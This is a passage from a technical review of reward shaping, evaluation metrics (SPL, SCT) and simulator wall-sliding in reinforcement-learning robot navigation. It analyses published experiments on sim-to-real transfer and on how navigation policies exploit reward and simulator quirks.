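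Discounting makes a counterexample possible. Suppose a robot can choose between two corridors to the goal. The short one is 10 m long, but 8 m along it the robot has to spend 20 steps turning between pieces of furniture. The long one is 12 m and straight. For the first metre of the long corridor, the shortest way to the goal is still back through the short one, so the robot's geodesic distance to the goal rises from 10 m to 11 m before it starts to fall.

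| Route | Length | Actions, including STOP | No discounting, bonus 2.5 | γ = 0.99, bonus 2.5 | γ = 0.99, bonus 10 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pivot, then drive straight | 10 m | 50 | 12.00 | 8.69 | 13.28 |
| Curve towards the goal | 10.9 m | 45 | 12.05 | 9.22 | 14.04 |
| Short corridor with furniture | 10 m | 61 | 11.89 | 8.93 | 13.03 |
| Long straight corridor | 12 m | 49 | 12.01 | 8.75 | 13.38 |

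At γ = 0.99 and with a bonus of 2.5, the short corridor has the higher return, although it takes 12 steps longer. Raising the bonus to 10 reverses the order, because arriving later then reduces the return more. The two returns are equal at a bonus of about 5. The claim is therefore true for some layouts and reward sizes, but the cause is the discounted penalty for distance, which a larger arrival bonus can outweigh.

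SPL can't measure any of this, since it compares only the lengths of paths. Yokoyama and colleagues therefore proposed *success weighted by completion time* (SCT):

$$\text{SCT} = S \times \frac{T}{\max(C, T)},$$

where $S$ is the same as in SPL, $C$ is the time the robot took, and $T$ is the shortest time in which a robot with its abilities could have reached the goal. In the open-floor example, pivoting scores 1.0 on SPL and about 0.90 on SCT, while curving scores about 0.91 on SPL and 1.0 on SCT.

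$T$ is harder to find than the shortest path because it depends on the direction the robot is facing and how fast it can turn. Yokoyama and colleagues estimate it with a planner that samples positions on the floor plan, connects them with arcs the robot could drive, and keeps rewiring the connections to reduce total time. *Waypoint Models for Instruction-guided Navigation in Continuous Environments* (2021) adapted the metric to robots that turn on the spot and to buildings with several floors.

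To test their claim about the reward, Yokoyama and colleagues multiplied the distance term by a factor that fell from 1 to 0 over the first 80 million of 150 million training steps. After that, only the bonus and the step penalty remained, so the return depended on when the robot arrived and not on how far it had travelled. They used each reward to train the standard robot and two unicycle robots, one with six actions and one with 15. The table gives the results in percent. To keep differences in success rate from distorting the comparison, the last two columns cover only the 87% of test episodes in which all six agents succeeded.

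| Robot | Distance term | Success rate | SCT, shared successes | SPL, shared successes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard | Kept | 94.2 | 71.3 | 95.1 |
| Standard | Phased out | 94.0 | 71.8 | 94.9 |
| Unicycle, 6 actions | Kept | 93.2 | 90.4 | 90.7 |
| Unicycle, 6 actions | Phased out | 98.8 | 93.7 | 91.6 |
| Unicycle, 15 actions | Kept | 94.4 | 88.4 | 89.7 |
| Unicycle, 15 actions | Phased out | 95.8 | 91.1 | 89.7 |

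Phasing out the distance term raised the unicycle robots' SCT scores by about three points and barely changed the standard robot's score. Yokoyama and colleagues conclude that the unicycle robots learned to use their abilities better once the reward stopped encouraging short paths.

The SPL results don't fit this explanation well. Without the distance term, SPL rose by 0.9 points for one unicycle robot and did not change for the other, but the robots' paths should have become longer if the term had been keeping them short. Even with the distance term, the unicycle robots took longer and much faster paths than the standard robot. The new reward seems to have made them quicker along routes of about the same length, perhaps because they spent less time slowing down or pivoting.

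The training algorithm may explain part of the gain. Yokoyama and colleagues used the DD-PPO settings, under which the advantage calculation relies mostly on the network's predictions for anything more than about 17 steps ahead. If those predictions are poor, immediate progress counts for more than it does in the full return. The gain could also be due to chance. The confidence intervals for the success rates are about as wide as 497 test episodes would give, so they don't measure how much the results would vary if the training were repeated.

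Yokoyama and colleagues also tested two of their agents on a real robot in an apartment, on two routes with three trials each. The unicycle agent took 48 seconds on average over paths of 7.0 m, and the standard agent took 74 seconds over paths of 6.8 m. The standard agent scored higher on SPL (91 compared with 89) but lower on SCT (37 compared with 57). This is good evidence for SCT as a metric, but it does not test the reward, because both agents had trained with the distance term phased out.

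A designer can also use a completion-time score as the reward. *When to Replan?* (2023) does this for an agent that decides when a robot should recompute its route. The agent earns the score when the robot reaches the goal and nothing if the robot collides or runs out of time.

### Bonuses for waiting and costs for moving

The step cost of 0.01 is negative and small, and both properties matter. Suppose a designer replaces it with a reward of 0.05 for every step on which the robot touches nothing. A robot that has reached the goal can stop and collect its bonus $K$, or wait one step and then stop. Waiting is better if

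$$0.05 + \gamma K > K, \quad\text{that is, if}\quad 0.05 > (1-\gamma)K.$$

At γ = 0.99, the right-hand side is 0.1 for a bonus of 10 and 0.025 for a bonus of 2.5. The robot should stop at once with the larger bonus but wait at the goal with the smaller one. With 450 steps left, waiting earns about 4.9 after discounting, compared with 2.5 for stopping.

A large step penalty has the opposite effect. Suppose the robot receives 2.5 for arriving and loses 0.05 per step, with no distance term, and the goal is 50 actions away. At γ = 0.99, the discounted bonus is 1.53 and the discounted penalties total 1.97, so the trip returns −0.45. Stopping immediately is better, with a return of −0.05. Adding the distance term raises the trip's return to 7.11.

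Without a distance term, even a step cost of 0.01 has this effect on long trips. With a bonus of 2.5 and γ = 0.99, a successful trip of more than 126 actions returns less than stopping at once. Yokoyama and colleagues used a reward with these values at the end of training. Their success rates held steady or rose, so the reward did no visible damage on their test episodes, but it could in larger buildings.

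Researchers have measured this bias in imitation learning, where an agent learns from demonstrations. A common method, generative adversarial imitation learning, trains a second network to distinguish the agent's behaviour from the demonstrator's. The agent's reward depends on how strongly that network classifies its behaviour as the demonstrator's. Depending on the formula, this reward can be always positive or always negative. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) compared the two in small grid worlds. Agents with all-positive rewards failed to learn the task in every environment, and their episodes always ran to the time limit. All-negative rewards worked well where completing the task was the only way to end an episode. Where an episode could end in other ways, they produced shorter episodes and a lower success rate than rewards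 that could take either sign.

This bias can also make a bad algorithm look good, because an agent that always tries to end the episode early will score well on any task where the aim is to finish quickly. *DERAIL* (2020) has a pair of tests to detect this. In both, the agent can either move back and forth between two states until time runs out or go to a third state that ends the episode. Every reward is +1 in one test and −1 in the other, so an agent that always ends the episode early passes only the second.

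A robot penalized for collisions can learn not to move. In *Embodied Visual Navigation with Automatic Curriculum Learning in Real Environments*, Morad, Mecca and colleagues (2020) trained agents to find objects in scanned buildings. A collision ended the episode and subtracted 0.25 from the reward. The agent earned 1 for reaching the target and 0.01 times the distance it moved in each step. The reward had no term for the distance to the target. Early versions of the agent spun in place to avoid the collision penalty.

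The sizes of the rewards make this unsurprising. A forward move of 0.2 m earns 0.002. If the agent has no chance of finding the target, moving forward is worthwhile only if the risk of a collision is below 0.8% per step, and an untrained agent in a cluttered room is likely to hit things more often than that. Spinning incurs no penalty. An agent that reliably found targets would earn far more, but Morad and colleagues describe spinning as a local maximum that is difficult to escape. They fixed this by adding a reward of 0.25 whenever the agent reached a spot some distance from everywhere it had already been in the episode, which was enough to offset one collision.

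A progress reward that is too large relative to the collision penalty causes the opposite problem. In *Sim-to-Real Transfer with Incremental Environment Complexity for Reinforcement Learning*, Chaffre, Moras and colleagues (2020) trained a wheeled robot with a reward of 500 for reaching the target, a penalty of 550 for a collision, and a reward for reducing the straight-line distance to the target. During training, the robot drove towards the target even with an obstacle in view, and crashed into the obstacle. In response, they reduced the progress reward at higher speeds. Using straight-line distance probably made the problem worse, because it rewards driving at an obstacle when geodesic distance would reward going around it.

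In *Reward criteria impact on the performance of reinforcement learning agent*, Dayal, Cenkeramaddi and Jha (2022) trained a deep Q-network, a neural network that estimates Q-values, on a point-goal task with different reward functions. They sorted the functions into balanced, skewed positive and skewed negative classes by the percentages of positive and negative rewards the agent received, and compared these with a benchmark class. The skewed negative class had much less variance than the benchmark but converged more slowly. A designer might therefore accept slower training in exchange for more consistent results.

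The percentage of positive rewards is not enough to predict what an agent will do. Under the standard indoor reward, an agent receives 0.24 for a forward step along the shortest path and −0.01 for a turn. If the step penalty rises from 0.01 to 0.2, these rewards become 0.05 and −0.2. The percentage of positive rewards on a given route stays the same, but the total penalty for 50 actions rises from 0.5 to 10.

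### Training without the distance term

The main argument for the progress reward is that agents may learn nothing without it. In *Good Actions Succeed, Bad Actions Generalize*, Song (2025) trained point-goal agents in four scanned buildings with a success bonus of 2.5, the usual distance term and a step cost of 0.0001. When Song removed the distance term, the agents failed completely. In principle, the step cost should be enough to teach an agent to take short paths. Song argues that the agents failed because the network's estimates of future reward are too inaccurate for such a distant signal to guide individual steps. Song reports the result in a single sentence, without giving success rates or testing other step costs, so it is unclear how general the failure is.

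Yokoyama and colleagues kept the distance term early in training for a related reason. An agent that rarely reaches the goal receives mostly step penalties, which it can avoid by stopping immediately. Once their agents had learned that a large bonus was available, they kept going to the goal after the distance term disappeared. The two experiments suggest that an agent needs the term to discover the goal but not to keep pursuing it.

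Smaller tasks may not need reward shaping. Khabibullaev and Dandekar trained PPO agents on 9-by-9 grids, where the agent had to find the single gap in a wall or a line of lava. It saw only nearby squares and had no memory. With the wall and a 7-by-7 view, agents without shaping reached the goal in every final test episode. With the lava, they succeeded in 76%. A potential based on geodesic distance raised this to 93%. One based on straight-line distance gave 61%, but the difference from no shaping could easily be chance. Agents without shaping failed mainly because they never found the gap, and only shaping with geodesic distance helped them find it.

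The study also tested a bonus for getting closer to the goal with no penalty for moving away, as in the bicycle experiment. None of the 20 agents trained with it learned the task, and nearly all their episodes in the final tests contained loops.

Their other shaping rewards followed the exact potential-based formula. The potential was minus the distance to the goal, scaled to −1 at the start, and was set to zero at the goal and in the lava. Stepping into lava ended the episode, so an agent halfway to the goal gained 0.5 by dying, compared with at most about 0.12 for a step in the right direction. Dying was never the best policy, because reaching the goal earned the same total shaping reward plus the task reward. But in the first 500,000 training steps, agents with the 7 by 7 view died in 53% of episodes with the straight-line potential and 29% with the geodesic one, compared with 23% without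 shaping. The plain difference used indoors would reward the agent only for the change in distance on its last step, so it would not create this incentive to die.

The exact formula also gives an agent a small positive reward for standing still far from the goal, whereas the plain difference gives it nothing. When Khabibullaev and Dandekar reduced the view to 5 by 5 squares, three of ten agents with the geodesic potential never learned to get past the wall. They went in loops until time ran out and collected more undiscounted reward than they would have by reaching the goal. The cause remains unknown. The per-step reward seemed the obvious explanation, but two of ten agents still failed after Khabibullaev and Dandekar shifted the potential so that standing still gave the agent a small negative reward.

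## Agents that slide along simulated walls

The progress reward depends on where the simulator puts the robot after each action. When the robot drives into a wall at an angle, Habitat slides it along the wall by default, whereas a real robot would stop. This rule comes from game engines. *Integrating Egocentric Localization for More Realistic Point-Goal Navigation Agents* (2020) explains that it gives players smoother control. MINOS, DeepMind Lab and AI2-THOR, three other simulators used in navigation research, also slide agents by default.

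### The geometry of a slide

Suppose the robot is touching a corridor wall and faces 30 degrees into it, with the goal farther down the corridor. A forward action should move it 0.25 m. In the simplest version of sliding, the simulator drops the part of this movement into the wall and keeps the part along it, which is 0.25 × cos 30°, or about 0.217 m. If the reward is progress minus 0.01, the action earns 0.207. If the simulator blocked the robot instead, the action would earn −0.01.

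The robot could turn parallel to the wall first. Three 10-degree turns reduce its reward by 0.03, and each forward action then earns 0.24. Without discounting, turning first earns more than scraping along the wall only if the robot has more than about 4.8 m of wall ahead of it. The robot also doesn't have to line itself up with a doorway. If the doorway lies in the direction of the slide, the robot can keep pushing towards a goal on the other side of the wall until it reaches the doorway.

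Corners add an error in the recorded path. Suppose that within one step the robot slides 0.12 m along one side of a cabinet, rounds the corner and moves 0.09 m along the next side. It has travelled 0.21 m. Habitat records the straight line between the two end positions:

$$\sqrt{0.12^2 + 0.09^2} = 0.15 \text{ m}.$$

That line passes through the cabinet. If the shortest walkable route is 10 m and the robot travels 10.6 m with eight such corners, the recorded path is 10.12 m long and SPL is 0.99 instead of 0.94. With the DD-PPO bonus of 2.5 times SPL, the error adds about 0.11 to the reward. This is small compared with the value of arriving at all, but sliding also helps the robot arrive, because it doesn't get stuck when it misjudges a corner.

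Kadian, Truong and colleagues called this behaviour "cheating by sliding" in *Sim2Real Predictivity* (2020). They found agents whose recorded paths cut through walls and were therefore shorter than the shortest possible path.

### Nine agents in a room and in its replica

Kadian and colleagues tested whether an agent that does better in simulation also does better on a robot. They put tall cardboard boxes in a 6.5 by 10 m laboratory room, scanned it in 3D and loaded the scan into Habitat. Nine point-goal agents each drove the same five routes three times in each of three box layouts, both in the simulated replica and on a LoCoBot, a small wheeled robot. This gave 405 runs in each setting.

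To compare the two settings, the team used the ordinary Pearson correlation across agents, which they call the *Sim2Real Correlation Coefficient* (SRCC):

$$\text{SRCC} = \frac{\sum_i (s_i - \bar{s})(r_i - \bar{r})}{\sqrt{\sum_i (s_i - \bar{s})^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i (r_i - \bar{r})^2}}$$

Here $s_i$ is agent $i$'s score in simulation and $r_i$ is its score on the robot. The SRCC does not depend on the overall level of the scores, so a simulator that overstated every agent's success rate by 20 points would still have an SRCC of 1 and be useful for choosing between agents.

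The 2019 Habitat Challenge, a competition for navigation agents, had sliding on, and its settings gave an SRCC of 0.18 for success and 0.603 for SPL. Kadian and colleagues then tested sliding on and off at 11 levels of motion noise, without retraining the agents. Turning sliding off and using no noise worked best, raising the SRCC to 0.844 for success and 0.875 for SPL. Of the 36 pairs of agents, the number whose order by SPL differed between simulation and reality fell from nine to five.

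The improvement is probably real but smaller than it looks. In the sliding simulator, all but one of the agents succeeded almost every time, so their success rates had little variation for the robot's results to correlate with. That is a good reason to distrust the simulator, but it also means the correlation of 0.18 is partly due to the test being too easy. The sample of nine agents is also small, so both correlations are uncertain. By the usual approximation, the 95% interval around 0.18 runs from −0.55 to 0.75, and the one around 0.844 runs from 0.41 to 0.97. Kadian and colleagues also picked the best of 22 settings using the same nine agents for which they report the result, and they did not check it on new agents.

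### Did training with sliding make worse robots?

The nine agents differed in their sensors and training. Some had a depth camera, some a colour camera, and some a colour camera plus a network that predicted depth from its images. The table gives their SPL on the robot and on test scenes from Gibson.

| Sensor | Sliding in training | Motion noise in training | SPL on the robot | Gibson SPL, sliding on | Gibson SPL, sliding off |
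| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Depth | On | 0 | 0.64 | 0.66 | 0.35 |
| Depth | Off | 0.5 | 0.59 | 0.68 | 0.59 |
| Depth | Off | 1.0 | 0.74 | 0.78 | 0.53 |
| Predicted depth | On | 0 | 0.58 | 0.56 | 0.32 |
| Predicted depth | Off | 0.5 | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.40 |
| Predicted depth | Off | 1.0 | 0.66 | 0.64 | 0.43 |
| Colour | On | 0 | 0.61 | 0.62 | 0.36 |
| Colour | Off | 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.56 | 0.43 |
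| Colour | Off | 1.0 | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.36 |

The three agents trained with sliding scored between 0.58 and 0.64 on the robot, averaging 0.61, while the other six averaged 0.55. Among the colour-camera agents, the one trained with sliding was clearly the best. Kadian and colleagues write that policies that exploit sliding "fail disastrously in the real world", but these results don't show that.

In Gibson, the agents trained with sliding lost between 0.24 and 0.31 of SPL when the simulator blocked them at obstacles instead of letting them slide. The agents trained without sliding and with full noise lost nearly as much, between 0.21 and 0.25. Any agent that bumps into things does better in a simulator that lets it slide past them. Much of the loss is therefore not evidence that the agents learned to exploit sliding.

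Training noise also complicates the comparison. The three agents trained with sliding had no motion noise in training, while the other six had some, so no two agents differed only in sliding. The results are therefore weak evidence about whether training with sliding makes agents perform worse on the robot. They are good evidence, however, that testing with sliding inflates scores. In the laboratory replica, the three agents trained with sliding averaged 0.77 with sliding on and 0.57 with it off, and the second figure is much closer to the 0.61 they scored on the robot.

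Wall-following alone would not have been enough to do the task. Kadian and colleagues built a planner with a full map that headed straight for the goal and followed any wall it met in the shorter direction, without ever getting stuck. It scored only 0.46 in Gibson, compared with 0.59 for one of the depth agents. On routes longer than 10 m, the planner scored 0.05 and the agent scored 0.23.

### What image-goal agents learn when they can slide

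Monaci and colleagues give a better controlled comparison. They trained image-goal agents, once with sliding and once without, and tested each agent in the setting it was trained in. An image-goal agent has to steer around obstacles and work out which way the goal lies by comparing the goal picture with its camera image.

One design stacks the two images and feeds them to a small network trained only from the navigation reward. It succeeded in 83.2% of episodes with sliding and 44.6% without. DEBiT, a larger design whose vision network was pre-trained to judge the relative position of two views, fell only from 90.5% to 81.7%. The small network seemed to come close to DEBiT without pre-training, but only when the simulator allowed sliding.

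Monaci and colleagues then took agents trained with sliding and tested them without it. For the small network, they used a variant that rearranges image patches and had scored 83.6% with sliding. The table gives success rates in percent, all from tests without sliding.

| Training | Small network | DEBiT |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Without sliding | 31.7 | 81.7 |
| With sliding | 54.6 | 59.5 |
| With sliding, then more training without | 65.7 | 79.6 |

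The small network performed better when trained in a simulator that differed from the test conditions than in one that matched them, even before any further training. DEBiT, as expected, performed best when trained under the test conditions.

The difference seems to lie in what the agents' vision networks learned. Monaci and colleagues kept only the small network's vision weights from the sliding agent, then trained them further and trained the rest from scratch. The success rate without sliding was 38.5%, compared with 6.1% when they kept only the weights for memory and action. They also froze the vision networks and trained a small add-on to estimate the goal's relative position from a pair of images. The estimate was within 2 m and 20 degrees for 41.6% of the pairs using the vision network trained with sliding, 31.9% using the one trained without sliding, and 96.8% using DEBiT's pre-trained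 network.

Monaci and colleagues suggest that an agent that cannot slide along walls keeps getting stuck early in training and so rarely sees the goal up close, which leaves its vision undertrained. The agents' failures fit this account. The small network trained without sliding usually stopped too early, as if it could not tell whether it had arrived. The one trained with sliding mostly ran out of time, often stuck against an obstacle far from the goal. Sliding thus made early training easier for a network that had no other way to learn to compare images, but it also taught the network to move in a way that fails when walls stop it.

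### Turning sliding off

The most direct fix is to make the robot stop when it touches an obstacle. Batra and colleagues configured Habitat this way for the 2020 object-goal challenge, citing Kadian and colleagues. *Focus on Impact* (2021) used Habitat's simulated bump sensor to block an exploration agent during training, and reports that the agent then explored real rooms on a LoCoBot without getting stuck or hitting obstacles. The test did not compare it with an agent trained with sliding.

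Sliding is on by default, which still matters because researchers inherit the setting. Monaci and colleagues checked the published code of six navigation methods and found that five turned sliding off. The sixth, FGPrompt, left it on. FGPrompt had reported 92% success on image goals, close to DEBiT's 94%, and was the source of the claim that a small network needs no pre-training. Benchmarks also differ in whether they allow sliding. According to *Bridging the Gap Between Learning in Discrete and Continuous Environments* (2022), agents may slide in R2R-CE, a test of following written directions, but not in the similar RxR-CE, where they easily get stuck. *Image2Sim* (2026), a newer simulator, includes wall sliding.

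Pham and Luong (2026), in *Successful but Unsafe*, measured the effect of sliding on six published agents on R2R-CE. With sliding on, between 38.5% and 56.8% of the successful episodes included contact with an obstacle. Turning sliding off lowered the agents' success rates by 11.7 to 36.1 percentage points.

An agent can depend on sliding even if it was never trained on a reward in the simulator. *End-to-End Navigation with Vision Language Models* (2024) steers a robot by prompting a general-purpose vision-language model to choose where to go next. The robot's success rate at finding objects in Habitat was 50.4% with sliding and 12.9% without. Reward training can strengthen the habit of pushing along walls, but a large drop in success when sliding is disabled does not by itself prove that reward training contributed.

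### Modelling the robot's motion

Blocking corrects what happens on contact, but the usual simulator also gets ordinary movement wrong. It moves the robot 0.25 m in an instant, whereas a real robot takes time to speed up and slow down. Bono, Poirier and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to navigate efficiently and precisely in real environments*, added this delay to Habitat. Their agent chooses a forward speed and a turning speed three times a second. Between decisions, the simulator updates the robot's actual speed $v$ 30 times a second, using a model in which

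$$\ddot{v} = f^2 (v^* - v) - 2 \zeta f \dot{v}.$$

Here $v^*$ is the commanded speed, $f$ sets how quickly the robot responds, and $\zeta$ sets how strongly the response is damped. The model has separate values of $f$ and $\zeta$ for speeding up and slowing down, and for driving and turning. Bono and colleagues estimated all eight values from recordings of a real robot.

*Reasoning in visual navigation of end-to-end trained agents* (Janny, Poirier and colleagues, 2025) repeated the comparison with an improved agent. The table gives success rates in percent from both experiments, first in the simulator where each agent trained and then on the robot.

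| Movement in training | 2024, training simulator | 2024, robot | 2025, training simulator | 2025, robot |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed steps and turns | 92.7 | 15 | 91.6 | 0 |
| Speeds that change instantly | 98.0 | 20 | 98.3 | 10 |
| Speeds with the motion model | 97.4 | 40 | 97.6 | 92.5 |

All the agents did well where they had trained, so those scores did not predict how they would do on the robot. In the 2024 experiment, each robot figure comes from 20 episodes, so the gap between 20% and 40% is four episodes and could be chance. The 2025 gap is far too large to be chance. However, the rise from 40% to 92.5% between the two experiments has other causes. Janny and colleagues trained for longer and altered the camera images at test time, and the image change alone added about 15 points. They also counted a real run as a success within 1 m of the goal, whereas Bono and colleagues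 required 0.2 m.

A designer can also learn a correction to the simulator without writing down a model of the robot. Truong, Chernova and Batra (2021), in *Bi-directional Domain Adaptation for Sim2Real Transfer of Embodied Navigation Agents*, trained a small network to predict the difference between where the simulator puts the robot and where it really ends up. Because the pandemic kept them from using a robot, they used a second, noisier simulator in place of the real world. With this network and another that adapts camera images, their agent matched one fine-tuned on 585,000 movements in the second simulator while using only 5,000. They estimated that this would reduce data collection from 836 hours to 7.

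Only tests on a real robot can catch errors that nobody thought to model, but these tests are slow. The 405 robot runs by Kadian and colleagues took 40.5 hours with a person watching, while the same comparison in the replica took less than a minute. A reasonable compromise is to check the simulator with a limited number of robot runs, as they did, and then compare new agents in simulation. The check needs repeating when the robot or the type of agent changes.

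### Why a new reward may not be enough

A designer could leave sliding on and subtract a penalty from the reward for each contact. With a penalty of 0.1 in the corridor example, the agent would lose 1 point over ten sliding steps, but 0.03 by turning away from the wall. An agent that trained well on this reward should touch walls less often in the simulator. Bono and colleagues used that penalty and think it explains why their robot stopped for people and went around them, although the robot had never met moving obstacles in training.

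But the penalty doesn't change what happens after a contact. In a sliding simulator, the robot never has to back out of a corner, so it gets no practice at it. On a real floor, some contact is likely even with a careful policy. Bono and colleagues saw a related problem when their real robot got stuck in a doorway. It tended to leave the doorway and look for another route, probably because blockages were rare in training. They had to erase its memory every ten seconds, and added a hand-written rule that made it reverse after five seconds without moving.

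Janny and colleagues' results support the same conclusion. They trained all their agents with the contact penalty of 0.1, but the penalty could not make up for a wrong model of movement. The agent whose speed changed instantly in simulation reached the goal in only 10% of robot runs.

Under the old reward, pushing into a wall earns 0.207 when the simulator lets the robot slide but −0.01 when it blocks the robot, so blocking gives the agent a reason to steer clear even without a contact penalty. Pham and Luong found a similar effect when they added a lightweight collision guard to trained agents. The guard left success rates unchanged with sliding on, but raised them by 6.9 to 29.3 points for five of the agents when the simulator blocked them.

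Even then, a collision only delays the robot, whatever it hits, so a designer who wants to prevent damage still needs a contact penalty. None of these experiments trained agents with and without such a penalty in a sliding simulator and then compared them on a robot, so it is unknown how much a penalty alone could achieve.

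## Searching for objects the agent cannot yet see

A robot with a point goal can always estimate how far it has to go, but a robot told to find a chair has to search for one. The simulator stores the chairs' locations, so a designer can keep the usual progress reward and compute it from the geodesic distance to the nearest chair. The robot then gains or loses reward based on changes in a distance it can't work out from what it has seen.

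Early results with this reward were poor. *Auxiliary Tasks and Exploration Enable ObjectGoal Navigation* (Ye, Batra and colleagues, 2021) cites a DD-PPO agent that was rewarded for approaching the object and succeeded in only 6.2% of test episodes, although agents of this type had nearly solved point-goal navigation. A small example suggests that the problem is more complicated than the hidden distance alone.

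### Two rooms and one chair

Suppose a robot looking for a chair stands in a hallway, facing the wall. A study door is 1 m to its left and a dining room door is 5 m to its right. The chair is in the study with probability 0.4 and in the dining room with probability 0.6. In either case it is 2 m past the doorway, and the robot can see each whole room from its doorway.

Looking into the study first is the better plan. The robot travels 3 m if the chair is there and 9 m if it isn't, or 6.6 m on average. If it tries the dining room first, it travels 7 m if the chair is there and 13 m if it isn't, or 9.4 m on average.

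The progress reward for the first metre favours the worse plan. A metre towards the study earns 1 with probability 0.4 and loses 1 with probability 0.6, an average of −0.2. A metre towards the dining room earns 0.2 on average. The robot therefore usually loses reward for going to look in the study and gains it for setting off on the longer search.

The loss is temporary because the robot regains the metre when it turns back. Without discounting, the progress rewards add up to the starting distance whichever room the robot tries first. The table gives the average return of each plan, with 10-degree turns, the usual step cost of 0.01 and a success bonus of 10.

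| Plan | Average path | First metre of progress | Return, no discounting | Return, γ = 0.99 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Study first | 6.6 m | −0.2 | 14.93 | 9.58 |
| Dining room first | 9.4 m | 0.2 | 14.85 | 8.95 |

The full return ranks the plans correctly. The shaping theorem holds even when the potential depends on something the agent can't see, because the agent can't change its starting potential, whether or not it knows the value. The indoor formula's discounting bias is too small here to reverse the ranking.

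Hiding the distance to the object mainly makes the reward noisy, but the average reward is still informative. If 80% of the doorways with kitchen tiles behind them lead to an oven, a robot looking for an oven earns an average of 0.6 for each metre it moves towards such a doorway. This reward is hard to learn from because, without discounting, the reward for the first metre favours the dining room by 0.4, while the total for the episode favours the study by only 0.08. A network that predicts later rewards badly may learn to head for the room more likely to contain the object, however far away it is.

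Agents can overcome this. Wahid, Stone and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Object-conditioned Exploration using Distributed Soft Actor Critic*, used a hidden-distance reward of 0.1 per metre of progress. They added 1 for success and subtracted 0.01 per step and 0.05 for a collision, with no reward for exploring. Their agents learned to peek into rooms, turn back if the object seemed unlikely to be there, and turn in place to look around. In unfamiliar homes, the best agent had a success rate of 0.68 and an SPL of 0.58. A scripted robot that toured the floor plan systematically scored 0.50 and 0.32, and people steering by camera scored 0.86 and 0.80.

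An oracle helped those agents by marking the target in the image whenever it was visible. Removing the oracle cut the average SPL across six kinds of object from 0.52 to 0.28. The experiment shows that an agent can learn to search despite being penalized for looking in the wrong place, but it doesn't show that the distance term helped, because Wahid and colleagues tried no other reward.

### Four ways to reward a search

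A designer who does not want the reward to depend on a distance the agent cannot observe can reward only success, or add a reward for newly seen floor or for getting the target into view. The next table shows the reward the robot would receive for turning to the study and walking to its door, which takes 13 actions. The amounts are illustrative, with 0.1 for each new square metre in a 12 m² room and 1 for the first sight of the chair.

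| Reward, in addition to the success bonus and step cost | Chair in the study | Study empty | Habit it may encourage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | −0.13 | −0.13 | Stopping at once, if success is rare |
| Progress towards the chair | 0.87 | −1.13 | Heading for the likelier room, however far |
| Newly seen area | 1.07 | 1.07 | Exploring after finding the chair |
| First view of the chair | 0.87 | −0.13 | Scanning rooms without approaching the chair |

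The area reward is the only added reward that gives the same decision the same value in both cases, and the only one that does not depend on chairs.

### Two comparisons with opposite effects on path length

Madhavan, Pal and Christensen (2022), in *Role of reward shaping in object-goal navigation*, rewarded agents for being near things they could see. These included the target and its "parent" objects, large items that tend to be close to it. When a parent $p$ of target $t$ is in view at a distance of $d$ metres, the agent earns

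$$R_p = R_t \times \Pr(t \mid p) \times 0.1 \times (1 - 0.15\,d),$$

where $R_t$ is the reward for finding the target and $\Pr(t \mid p)$ measures how closely the two objects go together. If that closeness is 0.5, the agent earns about 4% of the target reward at a distance of 1 m.

A second version avoids the need for depth images by replacing the last factor with $1 - \sqrt{A_1/A_2}$, where $A_1$ is the area of the object's bounding box when the agent first saw it and $A_2$ is the area now. An object's apparent width is inversely proportional to its distance, so this factor is roughly the share of the original distance to the object that the agent has covered.

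Madhavan and colleagues trained four existing navigation networks in the AI2-THOR simulator. The table compares the two shaped rewards with a plain reward for success minus a step penalty. All figures are percentages, averaged over five runs.

| Network | Success, plain | Success, depth | Success, box | SPL, plain | SPL, depth | SPL, box |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GCN | 33.1 | 31.7 | 35.3 | 10.0 | 5.5 | 8.2 |
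| SAVN | 34.7 | 32.2 | 39.6 | 11.0 | 6.6 | 10.5 |
| MJOLNIR-O | 58.8 | 66.4 | 66.3 | 18.5 | 11.6 | 15.8 |
| MJOLNIR-R | 65.5 | 77.1 | 69.7 | 24.4 | 15.0 | 16.8 |

Shaping raised the success rate in six of the eight comparisons and lowered SPL in all eight. For MJOLNIR-R with the depth reward, the average path efficiency of successful episodes fell from about 0.37 to 0.19. Madhavan and colleagues suggest that the agents explored around parent objects before heading for the target, and they don't regard this as a major drawback. GCN's success rate fell with the depth reward, even though it models relations between objects and they argue that dense rewards suit such networks.

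The formula gives some reason to expect long paths. It rewards the agent for being near an object rather than for moving closer, so it isn't potential-based. The paper doesn't state whether the agent can earn the reward repeatedly from the same object. If it can, the agent would earn as much from looking at that parent object from 1 m away for about 24 steps as from finding the target.

Wang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in RL-Based Methods for Object-Goal Navigation?*, found that a distance reward shortened paths. Their agent builds a map from depth images and an object detector. In this comparison, the trained policy only chose which corner of the map to head for, and a built-in controller did the driving. They compared two rewards:

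$$r_1 = r_{\text{exploration}} + r_{\text{distance}}, \qquad r_2 = r_{\text{exploration}} + r_{\text{success}} + r_{\text{step penalty}}.$$

The exploration term rewards newly explored area, and the distance term rewards progress towards the target. Wang and colleagues report in the text that $r_1$ raised success by 0.8 points and SPL by 2.5 points. Their table shows the same gain in SPL, from 43.3% to 45.8%, but a gain of 1.4 points in success, from 83.8% to 85.2%. With 1,000 test episodes, either gain in success could easily be chance.

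A better reward could have done little to improve this agent. With a detector tuned to the same kind of building, a rule that chose corners at random reached 83.8% success and 47.6% SPL without any policy training. When Wang and colleagues examined 120 failures by hand, they attributed 68 to the detector and only 15 to running out of time before exploring everything.

The two studies differ mainly in how they define distance. Madhavan and colleagues rewarded closeness to any visible, related object, so an agent could earn more by detouring past several of them than by taking a direct route. Wang and colleagues' distance term gives no extra reward for a detour. Madhavan and colleagues' baseline reward also had no incentive to explore, so any intermediate reward had more room to raise success than in Wang and colleagues' study, where both rewards already included exploration.

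Neither study isolates the effect of hidden distance. In Wang and colleagues' comparison, the distance term replaced the success bonus and the step penalty, so three parts of the reward changed at once. A designer could isolate the effect by training the same agent with and without the distance term and changing nothing else.

### Rewarding the agent for facing the goal

An agent can get close to an object without finding it. *Zero Experience Required* (Al-Halah, Ramakrishnan and Grauman, 2022) gives the example of an agent whose goal is a picture of an oven. The agent might stop near the oven, facing a book on the counter, and still receive the full success reward. From such episodes, the network could learn to associate the picture of the oven with the sight of a book.

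Their remedy for image goals is a reward for turning towards the goal view:

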